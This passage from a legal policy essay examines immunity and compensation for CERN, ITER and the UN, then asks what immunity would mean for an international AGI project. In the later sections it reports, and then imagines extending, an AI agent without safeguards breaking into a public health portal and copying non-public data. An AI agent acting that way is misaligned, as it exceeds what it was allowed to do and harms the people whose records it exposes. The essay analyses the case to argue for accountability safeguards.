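The change in the physicists' arguments isn't necessarily suspicious either. The summary of the 2008 review still says that any microscopic black holes should decay before reaching the detector walls, although Johnson describes the review as a retreat from the argument that black holes would evaporate to one based on cosmic rays. The group added an argument that did not depend on Hawking's prediction of evaporation, which is a sensible response to doubts about that prediction. Physicists who feared for their jobs presumably also wanted their families to survive, which gave them a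 reason to take any danger seriously.

Johnson's criticism of the experts is much more convincing as an argument about who should review a dangerous experiment than as a reason to think the reviewers were wrong about this one. A court could have reduced the problem by appointing its own experts, such as astrophysicists who study white dwarfs and have nothing to gain from a collider.

### No forum for questioning CERN

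Even a court victory would probably not have stopped the LHC. If Schröter had won in Germany, the German government would have had to argue for an energy limit in CERN's Council, where it had one vote out of 20. If Wagner had won in Hawaii, American agencies would have had to write an environmental statement about a machine they did not control. The Strasbourg court came closest to having the power to stop it, because it could have ordered all 20 member states to act, and together they control CERN, although only the states would have been defendants there.

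Outsiders therefore had no forum in which CERN itself had to defend its risk assessment and answer questions about it. Governments had more power, since Switzerland could have taken security precautions at CERN, much as France can order ITER to suspend its reactor. The lack of a forum probably did not change the outcome, because a fair tribunal with independent experts would very likely have let the LHC run. But the obstacles in Zürich and Hawaii were unrelated to the quality of the claimants' physics and would have stopped a well-founded warning too.

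## Who compensates outsiders if an immune organisation injures them?

If ITER or CERN injures an outsider, compensation depends mainly on whether the organisation is willing to pay. Both have promised by treaty to deal with such claims, but neither appears to have published a procedure that an outsider could follow. The injured person may find it easier to claim from insurers, contractors or the host state, because they do not share the organisation's immunity.

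### A contaminated farm near ITER

Suppose ITER is running and a faulty valve releases tritium into the irrigation water of the farmer near Cadarache. Shops refuse her vegetables and she loses €300,000. She is much less likely to fall ill than to lose money. Agile Nations, a network of governments that cooperate on regulation, estimates that the worst-case dose from an accident at a fusion power plant would be below one sievert, the level above which acute radiation effects become possible.

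Article 15 of the ITER Agreement requires ITER to "compensate appropriately or provide other remedies" for damage it causes, as far as it is liable under "the relevant law". The agreement does not specify which law that is. If tritium contaminated a farm in Provence, it would presumably be French law. That would help the farmer, because French law can hold people liable without fault for damage done by things under their control and for abnormal nuisance to their neighbours. She would still have to prove that the tritium came from ITER.

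However, the farmer could not enforce this promise in court, because Article 15 expressly preserves ITER's immunity. Only ITER and its members can use the agreement's own procedure for disputes. ITER would therefore judge its own liability unless it agreed to arbitration. If it agreed, the farmer could enforce an arbitration award, because such awards are an exception to ITER's immunity.

The Council must also unanimously approve the details of "compensation arrangements". Any one of the seven members could therefore block both a waiver of immunity and the arrangements for paying the farmer without one. It is unclear whether the Council has to approve each payment or only a general scheme. A scheme adopted before any accident would be much better for her, since no member would yet know what it would cost.

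ITER treats compensation as an operating cost, which all the members share. If a claim exceeds the year's operating budget and any insurance, the members must consult each other about raising the overall budget, which again requires unanimity. They do not have to agree to an increase. That hardly matters for a claim of €300,000, but it would matter a great deal if the release had ruined every vineyard in the valley.

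ITER would probably pay a small claim that was clearly justified. Under the agreement, it must give "special regard" to good relations with local communities, and it needs the French regulator's permission for each new stage of its work. The farmer would have difficulty if ITER disputed the facts. It could argue, for example, that the tritium came from nuclear installations at the Cadarache research centre next door. She would then need an independent judge, which Article 15 does not provide.

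The farmer's position would improve if the leak happened after ITER had closed. Once France accepts the site and the dismantling fund, ITER has no further liability for the installation unless it and France agree otherwise. France has no immunity in its own courts, so she could sue the French state there.

### Why nuclear liability law does not cover fusion

If an ordinary French nuclear power plant contaminates a farm, the farmer can claim compensation under the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty on liability for nuclear accidents. The plant's operator has to pay even if it was not at fault, a single court hears all the claims, and the operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee. In return, the convention limits the operator's liability in amount and time. A revised version, in force since 2022, sets the minimum liability at €700 million, or €70 million for low-risk installations.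 It also covers some costs of restoring the environment, if the authorities have approved the work and a court finds it reasonable.

ITER falls outside the convention, which defines nuclear fuel as fissionable material, such as uranium and plutonium. ITER will use deuterium and tritium, both forms of hydrogen. The states behind the convention considered including fusion when they revised the explanatory notes in 1982, but thought this neither possible nor necessary while the uses of fusion were still unclear. The committee that administers the convention can add other fuels only if they are fissionable. Grammatico-Vidal concludes that covering fusion would require an amendment, which could take several years.

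| | If the Paris Convention applied to ITER | As things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of fault | Not needed | Probably not needed under French law |
| Who is liable | Only the operator | ITER, and possibly its contractors |
| Who decides | A single competent court | No court, unless ITER waives its immunity |
| Insurance | Compulsory insurance or other guarantee | The ITER Agreement does not require any |
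| Limits on liability | In amount and time | No special cap, but ITER's funds could run out |

The farmer would gain most from the court and the insurance. But the amendment alone would not let her sue ITER in that court, because ITER would still be immune. Grammatico-Vidal therefore writes that ITER should waive its immunity for such claims at the same time.

Wolfram Tonhauser and Karoly Tamas Olajos describe the wider debate in *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 111* (2024). Opponents of including fusion in the convention argue that its hazards resemble those of a large chemical plant, which no special liability treaty covers. They also worry that including it would lead the public to think fusion is as dangerous as fission. Supporters reply that the convention already covers research reactors and waste stores with similarly low hazards, and that it protects victims better than ordinary law does.

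The comparison with a chemical plant is reasonable for a private fusion company but not for ITER, because a neighbour cannot sue ITER as she could sue a company. The worry about public opinion is a poor reason to give victims less protection, especially as an accident without clear rules on compensation could also damage fusion's reputation.

Discussion of whether to include fusion in the Paris Convention has gone on for years. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which looks after the convention, has a working group on the question. The group was already active when the convention's parties met in May 2025, according to NEA's *Meeting of the Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention* (2025). The parties heard another update in April 2026, according to NEA's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* (2026), but announced no decision.

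WNTI's *FELEX publishes paper on the liability regime* (2026) reported in February that FELEX, an independent group of fusion lawyers chaired by Tonhauser, had published a discussion paper on liability for radiation damage. In July, a presentation by Tonhauser and Olajos (2026) still listed liability among the subjects on which FELEX was preparing papers. ITER and the NEA are observers in the group.

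Some governments are moving fusion regulation further from fission law, which may make them less willing to extend the convention. A German draft bill would regulate fusion plants under the Radiation Protection Act instead of the stricter Atomic Energy Act, according to Jones Day's *Laser fusion is making great strides*.

### Claiming from an insurer or a contractor

French law lets an injured person claim directly from the liability insurer of whoever caused the damage. If ITER had suitable insurance, the farmer could therefore sue the insurer, which has no immunity. The insurer might object that a court cannot decide whether ITER is liable unless ITER takes part in the case, but it would still have to answer her claim.

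It is uncertain whether ITER will have insurance against nuclear damage. Grammatico-Vidal wrote in 2009 that insurers refused to cover such damage outside a regime like the Paris Convention. In 2010 ITER signed a €43 million insurance contract with a group of companies led by Zurich. The ITER Organization's *Insurance contract for ITER construction signed* describes it as cover for the construction and assembly of the plant, so it may not cover tritium released years later.

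In October 2025 two firms launched a fusion insurance facility at Lloyd's of London. Merpillat Guiraudet (2026), who works for one of the firms, calls it the first dedicated facility of its kind in *Fusion industry association annual conference 2026*. The British government will cover radiation claims connected with the programme for STEP, the country's planned fusion power plant, and has not announced a cap, according to Commercial Fusion's *UK government steps in as insurer of last resort*. ITER's members could jointly make a similar promise, but the ITER Agreement does not require them to.

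The farmer could also sue a contractor in a French court if the valve leaked because the contractor had installed it badly. The Paris Convention would have prevented this by making ITER the only party liable, but it does not apply here. If a third party instead takes action against the ITER Organization over damage that a contractor caused, ITER's terms require the contractor to compensate the organization.

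ITER may in turn give contractors some protection. Fusion for Energy's *Model direct service contract* lists a "Declaration Regarding Nuclear Liability of the ITER IO" among its applicable documents. If ITER promises in that declaration to reimburse contractors for nuclear claims, the farmer could sue a contractor and ITER could end up paying. But if nobody can trace the leak to a particular firm's mistake, she would again have to ask ITER itself for compensation.

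### An injured neighbour of CERN

CERN's neighbours are more likely to be harmed by its building work than by an exotic accident. Its 2025 feasibility study for its next large collider describes a tunnel about 91 kilometres long, more than three times the length of the LHC's. Digging it could, for example, crack the walls of a farmhouse.

If CERN damages a house in France, its treaties provide for arbitration with the owner, but for a house in Switzerland they provide only for "appropriate" arrangements. If a crane unloading a magnet for CERN damaged a warehouse in Hamburg, the 2004 Protocol would let CERN choose the procedure, which could even be a case in a national court.

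CERN has detailed rules for staff complaints and a standard arbitration clause for suppliers, but it has apparently published no equivalent for neighbours. The farmhouse owner would have to write to CERN and ask what it offers. If CERN offered nothing, a Swiss owner could ask a court to set CERN's immunity aside, as the Geneva pump supplier might.

Claiming from an insurer could again be simpler, because since 2022 Swiss law has given injured people a general right to claim directly from a liability insurer, within the limits of the policy. CERN does not appear to publish the terms of its liability cover, so the owner should ask for the insurer's name in her first letter. She could also sue the tunnelling firm, which has no immunity.

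### Why suing the member states usually fails

The members of ITER and CERN include some of the richest states in the world, so the farmer might prefer to claim from them. But courts generally do not hold members liable for an organisation's debts, much as shareholders are not liable for a company's. For ITER, Article 15 states explicitly that membership does not make a state liable for what the organisation does. It also preserves the members' own immunities, so if she sued Japan in Aix-en-Provence, Japan could raise state immunity as a further defence.

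The best-known attempt to make member states pay an organisation's debts concerned the International Tin Council, which tried to stabilise the price of tin and collapsed in 1985 owing several hundred million pounds. Banks and metal traders sued its member governments in London. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council alone was liable. The creditors later settled for £182.5 million, much less than they had claimed.

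The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules of international law, took a similar view in 2011. Under its articles, membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organisation's wrongful act. A member state can still be responsible in some cases, for instance if it has accepted responsibility for the act or led the victim to rely on its responsibility.

A host state can still be liable for its own mistakes. If the French regulator had overlooked an obvious fault in ITER's valves, the farmer could claim compensation from France in an administrative court. The Swiss disclaimer in Article 25 of the 1955 agreement concerns international responsibility, so it would not in itself prevent a similar claim in Switzerland.

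France may even have to pay when it has done nothing wrong. A domestic worker had won a judgment for unpaid wages against a diplomat posted to UNESCO in Paris, but his immunity prevented her from collecting the money. In 2011 the Conseil d'État held the French state liable because its treaties had left her with a loss that she should not have to bear alone.

The farmer could make the same argument about ITER's headquarters agreement. She would have to show that neither the agreement nor the law approving it excluded compensation, that her loss was serious, and that it affected few people. The last condition would be easier to meet for one ruined farm than for a contaminated valley. Nobody appears to have tried this argument over ITER, but it may be her best chance of winning compensation in court.

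### Cholera in Haiti

The United Nations faced claims on a far larger scale in Haiti. In October 2010 a group of its peacekeepers arrived from Nepal, where cholera had broken out. Sewage from their camp near Mirebalais contaminated a tributary of Haiti's longest river, which many people used for drinking and washing. The epidemic killed almost 10,000 people and made about 800,000 ill. In 2013 scientists appointed by the UN to investigate concluded that people associated with the camp were the most likely source.

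The UN's 2004 agreement with Haiti called for a standing commission to decide private claims, but nobody had set one up. In November 2011 lawyers for about 5,000 cholera victims filed claims with the UN itself. They asked for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each person who had fallen ill, as well as clean water, sanitation and an apology. The UN replied fifteen months later that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters, but it did not explain why a complaint about badly managed sewage was political.

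Victims of the cholera outbreak in Haiti sued the UN in New York in October 2013, in *Georges v. United Nations*. A 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity but also obliges it to provide a way of settling private-law disputes. The victims argued that the UN could not keep its immunity after failing to do this. The US government intervened in support of the UN. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and the appeals court agreed in August 2016, holding that the immunity did not depend on the UN fulfilling that duty. CERN's agreement with Switzerland has the same weakness, but a claimant in Geneva can at least invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not apply in New York.

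Public criticism achieved more than the lawsuit. In a 2016 report, Philip Alston, an independent human rights expert appointed by the UN, called the organisation's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the General Assembly that the UN was "profoundly sorry" for its role, but he did not accept legal liability. He also presented a plan to raise $400 million over two years to fight cholera and help the people it had affected most.

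The plan depended on voluntary contributions, and few governments gave much. By 2020 the UN had raised about $20 million, which was about 5% of the total, or $25 for each person who had fallen ill. The victims had received no individual compensation. The UN put the money into health, water and community projects instead.

A laboratory would find it harder to avoid paying than the UN did in Haiti. It has no peacekeeping mandate, and a claim over contaminated vegetables is clearly a matter of private law. There would almost certainly be fewer victims, and they would probably live in France or Switzerland, whose regulators could investigate and whose governments have far more influence over CERN and ITER than Haiti had over the UN.

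The UN regularly settles small claims, such as those for traffic accidents, but it refused to pay compensation in Haiti, where there were thousands of victims and the bill could have reached billions of dollars. A quick payment to one farmer would therefore be little evidence of what ITER would do after a serious accident. Like the UN in Haiti, ITER would then depend on governments to provide money they had not promised in advance.

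### Routes outside the courts

Auditors could be most useful before an accident. ITER's Financial Audit Board has one member from each of the seven parties and may examine anything with "potential financial implications". It could therefore warn the Council that ITER had no insurance or reserve for radiation claims. However, it reports only to the Council, and the farmer has no right to request an investigation.

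Ombudsmen can do little for an injured outsider. CERN's ombudsman serves the people who work there. The European Ombudsman investigates EU bodies, so an outsider could complain about Fusion for Energy, which is an EU body, but not about ITER itself.

The farmer has a better chance of obtaining documents, provided that she asks the French authorities. ITER can refuse to open its files because its archives are inviolable. But *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 111* notes that the Aarhus Convention requires its 47 parties to provide information on the state of air, water and soil. France and Switzerland are both parties. She could therefore ask the French authorities for their tritium measurements and use them to support a claim against ITER's insurer or a contractor.

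An injured neighbour could also ask her member of parliament to question the government. Asking a French minister why Europe had not proposed a compensation scheme in ITER's Council might embarrass the minister, but a European proposal would still need the votes of the other six members. Parliaments have more power through their control of national contributions. In 2008, the US Congress cut almost all American funding for ITER for budgetary reasons. But cutting contributions to help an injured neighbour would be self-defeating, because ITER would have less money to pay her.

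The World Bank gives outsiders more recourse than either laboratory does. It set up an Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam it was financing in India. Two or more people can complain that a project has harmed them, or probably will, because the bank did not follow its own policies. If the complaint is eligible and the bank's board approves an investigation, the panel can visit the site, question staff and examine internal files. It then publishes a report, and the bank's management has to propose a response.

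The panel cannot award compensation or stop a project, but its investigations can put pressure on the bank. In 2015 the bank cancelled its funding for a road in Uganda after residents complained to the panel about sexual abuse by construction workers.

A similar panel at ITER could establish whether the farmer's tritium came from the reactor, which may be the hardest part of her claim to prove. It would also be easier to create than a compensation scheme. ITER's Council can set up subsidiary bodies by a weighted vote if it cannot reach consensus, so one member might not be able to block the panel. The panel would not need a waiver of immunity. But the farmer would have good reason to doubt its independence if the Council could choose the panel's members and keep its findings secret.

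## What would immunity mean for an international AGI project?

Some researchers want several states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, through a joint organisation. They often mention CERN as a model, but say almost nothing about whether people could sue such a body. If negotiators copied the immunity clauses of CERN or ITER, the project would be exempt from most of the legal checks on AI companies. People in another country who were harmed by its AI could have even less recourse than CERN's neighbours.

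### What the proposals say about legal status

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal. A treaty would create the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would stop everyone else from training large models. The institution would be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would risk prison if they revealed secrets, and could not work on similar projects after leaving. The paper cites CERN and ITER as examples of large shared facilities, but does not discuss immunity, liability or courts. However, a state would have to prosecute scientists in its own courts for breaking the secrecy rules, because an international organisation has no prisons.

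*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It puts the project's cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. It rejects a CERN-type intergovernmental organisation, created by treaty, as too slow to set up, and recommends an EU Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, was running ten months after it was proposed. The blueprint's legal chapter covers hiring, funding and membership, but not immunity.

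This choice would matter a great deal to an injured outsider. A Joint Undertaking is an EU body, and EuroHPC's founding regulation lets the EU's Court of Justice hear claims for damage caused by EuroHPC's staff. EU law also protects an EU body's property from seizure without that court's permission. A European AI project in this form would therefore have some immunity, but outsiders could bring claims for damage to the Court of Justice. The think tank chose the form mainly for speed and flexibility, so this benefit to outsiders seems accidental.

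The research group Forethought prefers the example of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with about 60% of the votes and that an American company, Comsat, managed the system. That paper leaves enforcement to future work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a rough draft treaty that gives the United States 52% of the votes and puts half of the computing power on American soil. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones two-thirds of the votes.

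The draft has no clause on immunity, liability or disputes. If negotiators added immunity without changing the voting rules, the United States could decide every waiver by itself, and it could still block any waiver if they made waiver a major decision.

Intelsat did have immunity under its permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973. In 1991 an American appeals court held that Comsat was also immune from a rival's antitrust claim over what Comsat had done as the American participant in Intelsat. Forethought wants the AGI project to hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the AI. Such a company would normally have no immunity, but the Comsat ruling shows that a private partner can acquire some.

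The main official proposal of 2026 is for a body that would supervise AI development rather than a joint project to build AI. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission suggested that UN members consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reached agreed levels of capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China and Britain did not sign. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain wants to broker a global agreement through its G20 presidency. A body that only inspected other people's AI would have a stronger case for immunity than one that built its own, because governments would have more reason to obstruct it and it could do less damage.

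Chatham House at least mentions CERN's legal status under its convention when discussing how a CERN for AI could get researchers access to the best models. The lack of detail elsewhere is not surprising, because the idea of a CERN for AI has a low "policy readiness level", according to Brundage in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*.

### Which checks on AI companies would the project escape?

Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

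California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on "frontier" AI, the most advanced models, but only California's was in force by the end of 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The Paypers described the California and New York requirements in November 2026.

| Check | What it means for a company | What it would mean for an immune project |
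|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by states and individuals | Courts can award damages or order changes | Courts would dismiss the case unless an exception or waiver applied |
| California's law (since January 2026) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | California could not enforce it in court |
| New York's law (from January 2027) | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | New York could not collect a fine |
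| Illinois' law (from January 2027) | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors would need the project's consent |

The project's immunity in the United States would depend on its founding treaty. If the project sold a chatbot to American families and had only the protection of the general immunity statute, *Jam* suggests that US states could probably sue it much as they have sued OpenAI. But the treaty could grant broader immunity, and a treaty that binds American courts overrides state law.

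The state laws might not apply to a treaty body anyway. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a project funded by its members' contributions may have little revenue of that kind. The project could still promise in its treaty to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. That promise would be weaker than the law because no outside authority could punish the project for breaking it.

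Whistleblowers would lose more. An employee of a Californian company who reports a danger can rely on state law and a state court, whereas an employee of the project would have only the project's own procedures and a staff tribunal.

### Outside evaluators

A project with immunity could still admit outside evaluators by agreement, as AI companies do. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

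A treaty body could sign the same agreements, and could even give evaluators a permanent right of access, which would be more secure than a contract a company may decline to renew. But a damaging report about a company can also help a state or an injured customer sue it. A report about an immune project could embarrass its members, but could not lead to a judgment against the project unless they waived its immunity.

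### A breach in a country outside the project

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Another agency's website had already kept it out. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public.

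Australia's government asked for advice on whether to involve the federal police (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review. These include considering mandatory incident reports and options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government also plans an AI safety regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Most of these measures concern future incidents, but all of them could apply to a company that does business in Australia.

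Now suppose the agent belongs to an international AGI project in Singapore and the portal is in Brazil, which is not a member. This time the agent copies the records of two million patients, and some appear online. A teacher loses her job after her school reads about her psychiatric treatment.

**The patients.** The teacher should sue in Brazil first. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a Brazilian judge would not have to respect the project's immunity unless Brazil had granted it separately or customary international law required it. Collecting damages would be harder, because the project's property in member states would be protected from seizure. But if Brazilian firms owed the project fees for using its AI, a Brazilian court might order them to pay the teacher instead.

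Brazil's government might not welcome that. Under Forethought's plan, countries outside the project can buy access to its AI and receive part of its profits only while they are in "good standing", and the project's members decide which countries qualify. The members could also require Brazil to grant immunity before it gets any access.

If the teacher sued in Singapore, either CERN-type or ITER-type immunity clauses would block her claim, because neither has an exception for break-ins by software. She also could not rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, as she could if the project were in Geneva. A host country that is ideal for diplomatic reasons may therefore leave victims with less recourse.

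With CERN-type clauses, the project would have promised its members to provide "appropriate" ways of settling such claims, but Brazil could not enforce that promise because it was not a member. ITER-type clauses would add a promise to compensate for damage as far as the project was liable under "the relevant law". It would be unclear whether that meant the law of Singapore, where the agent ran, or of Brazil, where it did the damage. Any member could also block the arrangements for payment. If the project agreed to arbitration, an award would be more useful under ITER-type clauses, because the teacher could use it to seize the project's money.

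She might find it easiest to sue the Brazilian health ministry, which has no immunity in Brazilian courts and left a security flaw in its portal. But if she won, Brazilian taxpayers would pay the damages for the project's mistake.

The Brazilian government could examine its own servers, block the project's traffic and open a criminal investigation. It could arrest a project manager who visited Brazil, unless it had agreed to respect staff immunity. It could not force the project to hand over the agent's activity logs, which would be the best evidence of what the agent had done and who had allowed it.

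Brazil might not even learn of the breach, because a reporting clause like ITER's would require the project to tell only Singapore. Brazil could take up the teacher's claim through diplomatic protection, but the tribunals under CERN-type and ITER-type treaties are open only to the organisation and the states that have signed. Forethought's draft includes a promise to countries in good standing that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but it does not specify who would decide whether an agent's unplanned break-in had broken that promise.

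Brazil could also complain to Singapore. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. Singapore could reply that it had not known about the agent. Immunity would make this more believable, because Singapore's officials could not have entered the data centre to check.

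Suppose an engineer at an international AGI project told her managers that agents without safeguards might attack outside systems, and the project dismissed her. Under CERN-type clauses, she could use an internal reporting line and then a staff tribunal like ILOAT, which is slow and rarely hears witnesses. ITER-type clauses would also let her take her warning to a safety regulator in Singapore, which could inspect the project. She would still have to challenge her dismissal before the staff tribunal.

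Her immunity for official acts might not protect her. The head of the AGI project could lift it, as CERN's Director-General can, and she could then face charges in Singapore for revealing secrets.

**The host state.** Under CERN-type clauses, Singapore's inspectors could visit on agreed dates and ask questions, but they could not give orders. Singapore could take measures to protect its own security, but a break-in in Brazil would pose little threat to it. Under ITER-type clauses, Singapore's regulator could order the project to suspend the agent if the treaty required the project to obey Singapore's AI safety law. The regulator might also have prevented the breach by refusing to let the project run agents without safeguards.

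The regulator would still need to care about people in other countries, such as Brazil. France has a strong reason to supervise ITER closely, because an accident would harm people in France. Singapore, however, would share in the AI's benefits while people elsewhere bore much of the risk.

### The case for immunity

After an American export-control order on 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the best AI models, cutting off users around the world. Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access because of a purely American decision that they had no say in and no right to appeal. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

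A host could do the same to a joint project, and its courts and police could go further by searching a data centre, arresting the director or demanding the model's weights as evidence in a lawsuit. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and anyone who copies them can run it. A raid on an AGI project could therefore give one government the AI that all the members had paid for, whereas the magnets that Swiss police would find at CERN are of little use outside their tunnel.

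Private lawsuits could also let one country's judges decide for everyone. If a court had ordered a halt in the collider cases, it would have stopped a machine that belonged to 20 states because of a danger that almost no physicist believed in.

These arguments justify some protections much better than others. To prevent capture, a treaty has to protect the project's buildings, model weights and money from seizure, and probably protect its work from injunctions by national courts. The arguments do less to justify immunity from compensation claims, because an order to pay a Brazilian teacher €20,000 would not give anyone control of the AI. A hostile court could try to ruin the project with enormous awards, but the treaty could cap them or send the claims to an international tribunal.

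Immunity also works only against officials who obey the law. To stop the United States from taking over, Forethought proposes to supplement treaty promises by encrypting the weights, dividing them among the founding members, and giving those members' leaders access to kill switches for the data centres. A clause on inviolability would not keep out a government prepared to send soldiers into a data centre. It could still stop a prosecutor or a tax office, and most attempts to pressure the project would probably begin with officials like these.

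### The case against immunity

The doctrine of functional necessity would limit an AGI project's immunity even less than it limits a laboratory's. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. If the project's function were to develop and use such AI, it could call almost anything an official activity, from designing medicines to managing investments.

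The project might also be a business. Forethought expects it to earn profits and pay them to investors, including private companies. Many countries stopped giving each other immunity for commercial acts decades ago, and it is hard to see why they should get it back by running a business together. A competing company would have to pay for damage its AI caused, while the project could claim immunity and refuse.

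Immunity would be more dangerous if the project had the monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. Customers who distrust one AI company can now choose another, and an engineer who distrusts her employer can join a competitor. These checks would disappear if there were only one developer. If courts also could not hear claims against the project, outsiders would depend almost entirely on the member governments for recourse, and those governments would profit from the project.

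In Forethought's version, immunity could weaken a check on the project's most powerful member. The American government would control most decisions with 52% of the votes. American judges can rule against their own government, but immunity might require them to dismiss a case about the project, even though it wouldn't protect the project from the American president. This would undermine one of Forethought's main aims, making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

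### A safety exception with power to suspend

The treaty could make the project follow a host state's safety law and let a regulator stop its work, as France can do at ITER. The regulator could also set hold points like those at ITER. One should come before each very large training run, and another before the project uses a new model internally. The agent in the Australian breach was an internal one, so a test before public release would have come too late.

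But the power to suspend the project would also let the host control it. The host could halt work for political reasons and call it a safety measure, and a project racing competitors could not wait years for arbitration. Also, few countries have an AI safety law as developed as French nuclear law. Australia, for example, does not plan to introduce dedicated legislation until 2027.

Putting the data centres in several countries would create a further problem. A single national regulator could stop only the part of the project on its own territory, while a separate regulator in each country would give every host a partial veto. The members could create a joint inspectorate instead, but they would lose one of the strengths of the ITER arrangement, which is that the regulator does not work for the organisation it regulates.

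### An advance waiver with money behind it

The members could waive the project's immunity for certain kinds of damage when they sign the treaty. ITER and CERN already do this for road accidents, and an AGI treaty could add break-ins by the project's agents. The waiver would have to cover both lawsuits and the seizure of money.

A dedicated fund would be simpler for victims and would protect the project's other property from their claims. A fund of €700 million, the minimum liability that the revised Paris Convention sets for an ordinary nuclear installation, would take up about 2% of the European blueprint's budget. It would easily cover the teacher's claim, but if all two million patients claimed, each could receive only €350.

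The fund would therefore work best for small and medium-sized accidents. A disaster would exhaust it, and victims would then depend on voluntary contributions from governments, as they did after the cholera epidemic in Haiti. The members could promise to pay for all the damage, but might refuse because nobody can estimate the cost. Such a refusal would be a reason to ask whether the project should take the risk at all, since people outside it would bear the losses the members won't cover.

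### A claims tribunal open to outsiders

An international tribunal could decide claims from any country without giving the host's judges power over the project. The United Nations Compensation Commission is an encouraging example of handling claims on a large scale. It awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, using a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Individuals generally had to claim through a government, however. A tribunal for the project should let the teacher file a claim herself, because Brazil might not want to offend the project by filing one for her.

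The tribunal would have to exist before the project began any computing. Otherwise, victims might wait for a tribunal that is never set up, as they did for the UN's claims commission in Haiti.

Evidence would be the greatest difficulty. Thousands of AI agents from different developers may try to get into the same portal, and the project's logs might be the only proof that one of its own agents had succeeded. The project would want to keep the logs secret, sometimes for good reason, since others could learn from them how to break in. If it refused to hand them over, the tribunal could assume that the teacher's claim was true. The tribunal could also let independent experts read the logs in private, but then the teacher would have to accept a judgment based partly on evidence that neither she nor her lawyer had seen.

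### A staff tribunal with whistleblower protection

The engineer needs more than a ruling four years after her dismissal. The treaty could let a staff tribunal suspend the dismissal while it considers the case, and require the project to prove that it did not retaliate. It could also protect warnings to the safety regulator and the outside inspectors, even if the warnings contain secrets, and bar the Director-General from lifting the engineer's immunity over such a warning. Contractors' employees should have the same rights, particularly if a private company develops the AI.

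Even under these rules, a monopoly project with non-compete clauses would leave her with nowhere else to do similar work if she won her case but could not bear to return. Her colleagues would know this when deciding whether to report a problem. The tribunal would decide only whether the project had treated her fairly, so it could restore her job while the project continued to run the agents she had warned about.

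### Inspectors free to publish

A treaty could give outside inspectors permanent access to the project and let them publish their findings without its approval. This would be the easiest safeguard to adopt, because evaluators already do similar work at AI companies and publishing a report doesn't take control away from the members. The reports would also help the other safeguards work, since the tribunal could use them as evidence and Brazil might learn from them about a breach the project had not disclosed.

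The project would need to be able to redact some details, such as weaknesses that would help a thief steal the weights. If it alone decided what to redact, it could also hide its mistakes. An independent judge could settle disputes about redactions, but would usually hear national security arguments that are hard for outsiders to test. Inspectors could also only describe a danger, and members that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars might carry on despite a worrying report.

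### Who should decide on a waiver?

If the project's Council decided whether to waive immunity, as at CERN and ITER, its members would be judging a claim that could cost them money and reveal their secrets. Under ITER's rule, any one member could block a waiver, and in a project that included both the United States and China, one of the two would often have a reason to.

An independent panel of judges could decide instead. The treaty could require the panel to lift immunity whenever the claimant had no other fair procedure, unless the project proved that a lawsuit would endanger its independence or security. Judges already make a related decision under EU law, where only the Court of Justice can allow someone to seize the EU's own property.

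States might accept such a panel for damages but would probably refuse to let it permit injunctions or searches. The members would also have to appoint the judges, who might defer to them, especially when the project claimed that a case threatened security. Giving each judge a single long term would reduce this risk. If the project defied the panel, a national court could at least treat the panel's decision as a valid waiver of immunity and hear the case.

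### A project stronger than its host

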